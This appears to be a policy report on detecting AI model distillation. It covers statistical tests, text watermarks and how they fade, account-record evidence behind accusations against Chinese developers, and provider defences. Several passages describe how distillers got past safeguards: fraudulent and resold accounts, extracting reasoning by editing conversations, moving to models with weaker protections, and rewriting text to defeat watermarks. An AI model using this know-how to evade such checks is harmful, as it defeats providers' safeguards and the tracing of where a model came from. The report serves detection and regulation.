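A negative result can be very weak evidence against distillation. Rawat and colleagues detected only one of seven students of the teacher that didn't write out its reasoning. If C's teacher were equally hard to detect, and there were a 50% chance that C was its student, a negative result would lower that probability only to about 46%. A regulator should record such a result as "no finding" and not issue anything that C's developer could present as a clearance.

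### When A was never released

The table shows what an examiner needs for each test.

| Test | From the suspect | From the teacher | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based | Probabilities for text the examiner supplies | Answers, preferably with full reasoning | A model from before the distillation; known students to set the threshold |
| SCOUT | Written answers | Written answers to the same questions | Other candidates; known students to set the threshold |
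| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Probabilities or choices for each next token | Full reasoning on the training questions | Some of the training questions; dozens of trained shadows |
| Shadow models (Li and colleagues) | Written answers | Written answers | A shadow for each model; an undistilled model for comparison |
| Traces of questions | Probabilities for its own answers | Nothing | Questions from the suspected dataset |

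Suppose A's maker never publishes A and offers it only to a few partners, including C's developer. Inspectors can't query A, so they can't include it among the candidate teachers. They can still examine C, and if C's base is public, the weight tests in the previous section can confirm that base as the reference. But the reference-based test would compare C with candidate teachers that don't include the right one. It would find no match or, worse, wrongly match C to another model whose style resembles A's.

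Inspectors without access to A could use its saved answers instead, because the reference-based test needs only the text of a candidate's answers. Around two hundred answers obtained from a former employee or a leaked dataset could be enough, provided they include the reasoning and the inspectors can show that A produced them.

A published relative of A, such as an earlier version, is a weaker substitute. Some of SCOUT's verdicts went to close relatives of R1 instead of R1, which suggests that C might match A's relative if A is missing. But if the relative is unrestricted, C's developer can reply that C learned from that model, and the match would fit that explanation just as well.

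E is easier to examine in one respect, because inspectors can query its immediate teacher, C, which is on sale in member states. A match between E and C would support a case against E if the regulator had already listed C as restricted. Otherwise it would only connect two models of unknown origin, and it could also mean that C had learned from E or that both had learned from A. Release dates can rule out some of these explanations. To connect either model to A, the inspectors would still need A's answers or the records of the company that bought them.

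## Marking a teacher's outputs so that its students can be recognised

The tests in the previous section look for habits that A passed on by accident, so the examiner has to estimate how common those habits are in models that never learned from A. A watermark in A's answers removes much of that guesswork. In most schemes the pattern depends on a secret key, so a model that never learned from A would match it only by chance, and the examiner can calculate how often that would happen. But usually only the company that runs A can add the watermark, and it has to do so before C's developer collects the answers.

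### How a watermark works

To write each token, a model's software draws at random from the probabilities that the model has calculated. Most text watermarks change that draw. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe a well-known scheme from 2023 that favours a secret set of words:

1. Before each draw, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary, often half, on a "green list". Different preceding tokens give a different list.
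2. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

If "big" and "large" are equally likely to come next and only "big" is green, a bonus of 2 raises the probability of "big" from 50% to 88%. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the lists and count the green tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and fewer than one such text in 10,000 would contain 130 or more by chance.

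A large bonus makes the text worse. A bonus of 6 would raise a green token's probability from 1% to about 80% if no other token were on the green list, so the model would often choose a poor word.

Other schemes keep the probabilities unchanged and replace only the random numbers used to draw each word with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of one such scheme, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google DeepMind served marked answers to some Gemini users, whose ratings did not differ significantly from those of other users. The mark depends on choices between equally good words, so it is weak in short texts, exact facts and most code.

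### Why a student inherits the mark

If the teacher writes "big" after certain words more often than it otherwise would, a student trained on its answers learns that preference. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that students trained on watermarked text carry a weaker version of the watermark, and called such text "radioactive".

To test a student, Xu and colleagues take n passages that end in different pairs of tokens and measure g, the average probability that the student continues with a green token. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the p-value is at most

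exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 51% of the time. The p-value is 0.14 with 10,000 passages, which is inconclusive, but about 0.00005 with 50,000. An examiner who can request enough text can therefore detect even a slight preference. The calculation assumes only that the key is random, so the examiner doesn't need a reference model or a collection of models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs.

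### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The plain green list gives the same bonus to every green token, including words that a student would hardly ever use. Xu and colleagues instead concentrate the bonus on words that a student is likely to learn. They don't know which model the student will be, so a small proxy model stands in for it. The bonus for a token is proportional to

q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not,

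where q is the proxy's probability for that token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.7, a green token with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.18, while a rare green token with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues compared the two marks on school arithmetic problems. They trained 100 students on answers with each mark and another 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic version, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the examiner saw only the student's text. At a cut-off that no unmarked student crossed, the examiner identified 55% of the students trained on the new mark and 24% of those trained on the plain list. With only 100 unmarked students, the actual false positive rate at that cut-off could be as high as 3%.

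The mark made the teacher less accurate. At the strength used in this trial, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a weaker mark and 52% under a stronger one. A company would be unlikely to sell such answers to all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect it to mark only its answers to requests that look like distillation. The student might then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and both marks fade as the marked share falls.

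### Watermark Basins

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, look for gentler marks of the kind Claude uses, which leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged. They found that training on marked answers moves a student's weights slightly in a direction that depends on the key. Their test estimates that direction from text alone:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions. Have the teacher answer a separate set of questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used.
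2. For each answer, calculate how the weights of a small probe model would have to change to make that answer more likely. Average these changes for the suspect and for each key.
3. Remove the directions that unmarked models have in common, which reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
4. Measure how closely the suspect's average change points in the same direction as each key's, and rank the keys.

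The p-value comes from the formula in Chen and Du's shadow-model test, with decoy keys in place of independent shadow models. It can be as low as 0.001, and the examiner only has to collect the text that the teacher generates under each key, without training any shadow models.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students from 24 base models, each on 1,900 mathematics answers from one marked teacher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test identified 79% of the students when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' older text-only test identified 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

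Most of the students that the test missed had learned little mathematics, and Chang and colleagues conclude that escaping detection means giving up the ability that the developer wanted. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base were an exception. They solved 87% of a set of school problems, yet in the three-token version the test caught only 24% of these students, compared with 92% of those built on the instruction-trained version of the same model.

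The examiner also has to guess what the student was taught. In the three-token version, at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 83% of a group of students when it used new questions from the collection they had trained on. With two other sets of mathematics questions it detected 38% and 10%, and with programming questions 4%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about subjects the examiner didn't try.

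Three kinds of change weaken the mark:

- **Mixing.** The test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the student's training answers carried the mark. It caught over 90% of students when at least 75% did.
- **Rewriting.** When another model lightly rewrote the answers before training, the test still caught 90% of students at a false positive rate of 5%. After heavier rewriting it caught 5% or fewer, and the students' accuracy in mathematics did not suffer.
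- **Further fine-tuning.** Two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on other material, tried separately, reduced detection from 100% to 21% and 6%. Reinforcement learning left it at 100%, and compression mild enough to leave the student usable hardly affected it.

The figures for rewriting and further fine-tuning come from the three-token version.

After the further fine-tuning, an older test that examines the student's weights still detected at least 98% of the students in that version, but only when Chang and colleagues gave it the original training answers. An inspector who has those answers can more simply check them for the mark directly. If C's developer has to hand over its "in-house reasoning data", millions of tokens of A's marked text should give a very clear result, unless someone rewrote them heavily.

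### Marks inside the weights

The marks described so far depend on the software that draws the tokens, so someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the marks. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts the mark into the weights of mixture-of-experts models. The owner trains a few secretly chosen experts, which are specialised sub-networks, to favour a secret list of tokens. In one Qwen model, three of the 1,020 candidate experts are marked. To check a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the marked model to see where the marked experts would have acted, then counts the favoured tokens at those points.

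These results are for single texts, not whole models. The test recognised 92.5% of texts across eight marked models, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. It recognised 79% to 81% of texts from students of a different, dense design, and 60% to 66% of texts from a marked model after 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning. The mark lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4% but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 14%.

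An inspector who can query a model can combine the results from several texts. The test would flag about eight of ten texts from a student. If errors were independent, it would flag three or more of ten texts from a model not trained on the teacher's outputs only about 0.01% of the time. But a model's texts share a style, so the errors may not be independent. The inspectorate would have to measure the false-positive rate for whole models before relying on it.

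### Marks in behaviour and in meaning

Rewriting changes an answer's wording more than what the answer does, so some researchers mark the teacher's behaviour rather than the wording. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a Llama teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained Gemma, OLMo and Qwen students on those answers. The Gemma students ended answers this way 89% as often as the teacher, the OLMo students 81% and the Qwen students 45%. These figures don't measure how many students a test would catch.

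Yang and colleagues paraphrased the users' questions but not the teacher's answers, so they didn't test the kind of rewriting that weakens word-level marks. The lack of a secret key is a bigger problem for a regulator. Many models ask follow-up questions, so the examiner again has to estimate how often a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would ask them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, use a less conspicuous habit. They fine-tune a model so that its conclusions in one subject follow private templates of meaning, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The wording can vary. An AI judge then reads the suspect's conclusions on 100 ordinary questions and counts those that fit a template. Sun and colleagues estimated from unmarked models that at most 2.95% of innocent answers would fit. To keep the false positive rate for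 whole models below 0.1%, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

rounded up to 22, and report a match only above that number.

The test detected the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and condition, including compression, further fine-tuning and changes to the answers when the examiner queried the model. It produced no false matches among the unmarked models. A student also crossed the threshold when only 5% of its training data came from the marked subject. But the guarantee is weaker than one based on a random key, because it fails if an innocent developer's model writes such conclusions more often than the models used to set the 2.95%.

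The table compares the access and the cost that each method involves.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Cost in answer quality | What a detection refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprint | The key, sample answers from the teacher, and the suspect's text or probabilities | High at the strength tested | A whole model |
| Watermark Basins | About a million tokens of the suspect's text, and the teacher running under many keys | None in principle | A whole model |
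| Marked experts | One text, the secret seed, and the owner's marked and unmarked models | 0.4% lower accuracy, 14% higher perplexity | A single text |
| Follow-up questions | Answers to ordinary questions and an AI judge | Little difference in ratings by 20 people | A habit, counted answer by answer |
| Templates of meaning | Answers to 100 questions in the right subject, the private templates and an AI judge | Little, according to Sun and colleagues | A whole model |

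### Who has a reason to mark

A company that fears distillation has an obvious reason to mark its answers, since finding the mark in a rival model's output would help show that the rival trained on them. A mark that doesn't change the model's probabilities has almost no downside for the company. Anthropic, however, says it introduced Claude's text watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for its current models and many older ones. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to regulators, independent researchers and others.

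A mark can't reveal distillation from answers collected before the mark existed. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, so testing for it can't settle Kratsios's July allegation that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

The maker of A has no such reason to mark A's answers, and a mark might put off customers who want to train on them. The maker will add one only if an agreement makes that worthwhile.

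### Marks as a condition of trade

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers that offer systems generating text, images, audio or video on the EU market to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) specifies an imperceptible watermark for free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

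Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission reports that 103 organisations had signed the part for providers by 18 November. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

The EU wants people to be able to recognise AI-generated content. An agreement meant to trace student models would need to change three things.

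A restriction already keeps model A out of member markets, so members can't use the threat of exclusion to make its maker mark its outputs. They would have to require marks on every model before they know which ones they will restrict, or let A's maker sell its other models only if it also marks A's outputs. They could also require cloud companies to mark the outputs of models they run, because whoever runs a model controls how its outputs are sampled.

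A's maker could mark the answers it sells in member states and leave those it sells elsewhere unmarked. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, but a company with a motive to do so might find one. Inspectors could buy answers through ordinary accounts in other countries and check them for the mark. This takes a few long answers, whereas proving C's descent takes about a million tokens.

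**Keys.** Anthropic keeps its key and lets approved organisations use its detector. An inspectorate could not trust A's maker to run the detector honestly, so the maker would have to deposit the key. For a test like Watermark Basins, the maker would also have to run A under decoy keys. Anyone who holds the key can write text that carries A's mark and could use that text to incriminate an innocent developer, so members would have to guard the keys closely.

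Even a clear match would not show that a developer knew it was using A's outputs. D could carry the mark because its developer downloaded, in good faith, a dataset written mostly by A. A match is much less likely if the developer only picked up A's text from the web, since Chang and colleagues' test did not detect the mark when 10% or less of the training answers carried it.

Marking the outputs of unrestricted models could help even if A's maker refuses to cooperate. Suppose C's developer declares that an unrestricted model, G, wrote C's training data. If G marks its text, the data should contain G's mark, and an inspector can check for it with the help of G's owner. A missing mark is a good reason to ask for the prompts and invoices, though it doesn't prove the declaration false, because the data might predate G's mark or consist mostly of code.

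### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model can run it with software that adds no mark. A duty to mark answers therefore binds companies that host an open-weight model A for customers, but not a developer who runs A privately to train C.

According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU Code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models in the second draft. The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code recommends building the watermark into the model, but this is not binding. The legal duty falls on providers of AI systems, and companies that only supply a model may sign the Code voluntarily.

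An agreement could go further and bar companies in member states from hosting or building on open-weight models that have no mark in their weights. That would give a developer like Moonshot a reason to add one if it wants customers like Harvey. It would do nothing about models already public, and te Lintelo and colleagues' results after 1,000 steps suggest the mark would fade in versions that others fine-tune.

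Inspectors also need marks least for open-weight models, because the tests that need no mark work best on them. A mark would help most when A stays on its maker's servers, where the maker decides whether to apply it.

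## Account records and the claims that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

Most public accusations of distillation since 2025 rest on account records, not on watermarks or tests of the student model. A company that sells access to a model can see which accounts queried it, when, from where and with what prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have used such records to accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of collecting answers on a large scale. The records can be strong evidence that someone collected answers, but much weaker evidence of what they did with the answers.

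### The accusations of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. About a week later, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that the previous autumn Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people it believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Neither company published the records. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared, according to Taipei Times (2026).

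In April 2025, the House of Representatives' select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. Its report quoted a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The statement made the allegation more specific. The report gave the allegation official weight but added little independent evidence, because the committee relied largely on OpenAI for its finding.

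DeepSeek's most detailed reply came in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with the reviewers' questions and DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also admitted that V3's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Nature's news staff that he couldn't be certain R1 had not trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could work without those outputs.

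Peer review can't settle the question, because reviewers judge whether a published method would work and don't normally inspect a developer's training files. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's statements could both be true if DeepSeek's employees collected OpenAI's answers for experiments, for grading or for another model, and trained R1 without them. To find out, someone would have to compare OpenAI's records with DeepSeek's training data, and neither company has published what it holds. The behavioural test that ranked o1 near the top of R1's possible teachers can't replace that comparison.

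In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) nevertheless stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He added that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models generated the data, since external data can come from many places.

### The reports of February 2026

OpenAI sent the committee a memo on 12 February 2026. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes its main allegations. OpenAI alleged that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also alleged that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Reuters asked DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, about the memo but got no immediate reply.

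The memo was more specific than OpenAI's statements from a year earlier. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats the memo as new evidence that China relies on distillation to get around chip controls. But the conduct OpenAI described was gaining access and collecting answers. OpenAI inferred that DeepSeek was using those answers to train its next models.

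Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its queries were to Claude, so they don't confirm that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, although they make it more plausible that DeepSeek used American models in its research. There were still about a fifth as many queries as examples DeepSeek used to train its own R1 students, and 150 times as many as examples in the s1 dataset. But DeepSeek used some of the queries to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria,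 which produces scores for reinforcement learning, not text for a student to imitate.

### NSTM-4 and the Chinese replies

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security, the memorandum cites information held by the US government, which outsiders can't examine. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for exposing proprietary information. That headline, like several others, goes further than the memorandum by implying that the Chinese state is responsible. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China".

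NSTM-4 focused more on cooperation with American developers than on punishment. The government would encourage developers to share information, help them detect unauthorised extraction, and work with them on ways to hold offenders accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies issued an advisory in September accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation.

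China rejects the accusations. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report from August, China says that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American firms have done similar things. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls NSTM-4 part of a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to American unease about China's open models. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reported in November. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

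Moonshot also denied Kratsios's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and credited its own innovations. Anthropic's later findings support only part of the allegation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Moonshot collecting reasoning from Claude, but mostly from Opus models. The only distillation case in the report that involved Fable appears to be an attempt by Zhipu (Z.AI), which gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

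Distillation is common and often lawful. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, and DeepSeek lets anyone distil R1. American companies object to distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission.

Breaking those terms isn't necessarily theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law on the facts the companies describe. It also warns that if every breach of a company's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limit. It considers false identities and faked credentials the more serious legal issue, because they could support civil or criminal claims under computer-fraud law. An origin rule would instead depend on whether C's developer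 trained C on A's answers, even if the developer used its real name to query A.

### What account records can prove

Anthropic's September report names seven Chinese developers and gives much higher counts than its February report.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
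| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

An account opened under a false name can still reveal its user through payment details, network addresses and technical data about each request. In the February cases, Anthropic noticed that accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and it traced them to specific researchers. Data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, but this is weaker evidence on its own because many companies work on similar products at the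 same time.

Resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed every request from such a network to one company would blame that company for other customers' requests.

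A provider can count each account's exchanges exactly, but the total it attributes to a company depends on which accounts and dates it includes. In a letter to US lawmakers described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September figure for May to July works out at about 1.6 million a day. Outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba sent many more requests after early June or Anthropic linked more accounts to it.

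A single account can look ordinary. The February total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might exceed. The pattern that suggests distillation appears only across accounts, when hundreds of them send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Timing can also be revealing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. A company comparing the new model with its own might have done the same, though probably not with millions of requests.

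Even a correct count of exchanges doesn't show how many answers a student trained on. Zhipu generated over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, but used most of them to clean up text it had already collected, according to Anthropic. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in another ten-day period and returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training, but the rest may have been used only to answer customers.

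The records also usually end when the answer leaves the provider's servers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic explains how Alibaba collected the reasoning, but not how Anthropic knows which models Alibaba trained on it. The records cannot be used to measure how much Qwen gained, because that requires a comparison with a version trained without Claude's answers.

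Account records can show what a developer plans to do with a model's answers, because developers now use models like Claude to write their training code. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If those requests named the student model and the dataset, they would be close to proof of distillation. A careful developer could avoid leaving this evidence by writing the code with another model.

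Account records can also omit the developer. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a company with no obvious connection to it. C's developer could likewise buy A's answers from a reseller without ever opening an account, and an inspector would then need the reseller's sales records.

The company with the most complete records on model A does not want to share them, but some of the evidence may be held in member states. The American cases involved cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API, and if a platform in a member state hosts A, it will hold some of the same data. Payment companies and resellers may hold more. A regulator could require these businesses to keep and disclose their data, then use it to decide whose training files to inspect.

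### What Chinese papers and patents show

Published research can provide the link that account records lack, because researchers name the teacher model, describe the data and identify the student model. Reuters reviewed such material twice in 2026. Its August review covered more than 80 academic papers and patents, many compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Its November review covered more than 300 documents, including the Shanghai Jiao Tong project described earlier.

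The August review covered military and security research. AsiaOne reports that researchers in a People's Liberation Army intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

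The November review included work by leading companies. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to help train a small model.

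These admissions are much stronger evidence of training than a provider's count of exchanges. They show that distillation from American models was widespread and that many researchers saw no need to hide it. But the students in these examples are mostly small or specialised, and several of the teachers were old by the time of the reviews. The papers don't show how DeepSeek trained R1 or how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Because Reuters looked for documents about distillation, the number it found doesn't show what share of Chinese AI research depends on it.

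Some of the military examples don't concern American models. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology, for instance, used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it could run on a drone. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, AsiaOne reports, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

A regulator can search papers and patents at little expense, and can start before it has access to anyone's records. These searches will probably work less well once a rule is in force, because researchers will stop naming the teacher model if they could lose a market by doing so.

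### How much distillation contributed

The US official called distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave Reuters a figure. Anthropic has argued that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures by Anthropic and the US agencies don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

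One of the best figures supporting a large effect comes from Anthropic's own experiments. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while a student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. This difference of 8.6 percentage points is a substantial gain on a skill that Chinese developers targeted heavily. But Anthropic trained these students itself, and the comparison doesn't show how much Alibaba or DeepSeek gained with their own models and data, or how well the student would have done with no help from Claude.

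The best evidence against the claims is DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, a model it trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of reasoning. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 report, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek could have achieved most of R1's improvement in mathematics without reasoning traces from OpenAI. Other groups' success with similar methods makes this more credible.

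The web data used to train V3's base model contained OpenAI's answers, so R1-Zero doesn't show that the base was uninfluenced by OpenAI. R1-Zero also predates the large campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. Chinese developers may have depended little on reasoning traces from American models in early 2025 and much more a year later, when they were competing on programming and long tasks for AI agents.

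Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is sceptical of the February accusations, arguing that the benefits of distillation are very uneven and that most uses are benign. NSTM-4 acknowledges that foreign developers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

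Each side has an interest in its answer. Anthropic supports chip controls and has argued that people wrongly take China's progress as a sign that the controls don't work. If that progress came largely from distillation, the controls look more effective. Chinese developers would rather credit their own engineers. The evidence suggests that distillation saved Chinese developers time and computation, especially on programming and agents, but it doesn't establish that distillation was the main reason they caught up.

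### How providers blocked distillers

Providers first made accounts harder to open and suspicious requests easier to spot. By February 2026, Anthropic had built classifiers to flag requests resembling distillation and had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups. It also shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. By September it was trying to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together, because a reseller can quickly replace a single banned account. It also required some users to verify their identity.

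Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that newer measures had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. According to 许, the measures have three layers:

1. **Protecting the reasoning.** API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation with certain newer models, a common way of getting a model to reveal its reasoning. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
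2. **Blocking requests.** A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, including disguised ones. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%.
3. **Raising the cost of trying again.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for most blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of the first attempt.

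A false positive rate of 0.1% can still affect many ordinary customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt at extraction, and a classifier catches 90% of attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 attempts and 999 ordinary requests, so slightly more than half of the blocks are mistakes. That accuracy may be acceptable when a customer can rephrase a blocked question, but it would be too low to justify banning an account, let alone accusing a company of distillation.

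The 90% to 99% reduction refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it describes the evidence as early. Even a 99% reduction may leave enough data to train a student model. Applied to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, it would leave about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

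Distillers can also move to another provider. Anthropic found that after Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's employees, they switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't measure how much less Chinese developers collected overall. Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar defences.

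Providers lose sales when they adopt these defences, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell them trillions of tokens. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion tokens would be worth $10 million. The maker of A may welcome that income, so an agreement can't depend on it adopting Anthropic's defences voluntarily.

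### The delayed releases of November 2026

By late November, the defences appeared to be slowing some Chinese developers. The Business Times reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Tighter US chip rules also took effect on 19 November, requiring data centres outside China to have a licence before giving Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

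The reported delays have different causes:

| Developer | Delay | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| Z.AI | Release could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | New limits on computing power |
| Moonshot | Time between major releases could double from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing power |

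Only the first of these delays had already happened. The chip rule can explain little of that delay, because it took effect more than halfway through the month. The safeguards are a plausible cause, since Anthropic had introduced its strongest protections between late August and October. But the source called them only part of the reason, and models often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons. GLM-5.5 is also very large, at about 3 trillion parameters.

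The longer delays are forecasts, and the people who made them attribute the delays to chips. Moonshot's forecast also assumes that it loses all its overseas computing power, which the new rule may not cause. The reports don't include a forecast of how long Moonshot's releases would take if it lost access to American models' answers but kept its chips, so they can't show which measure would affect the company more.

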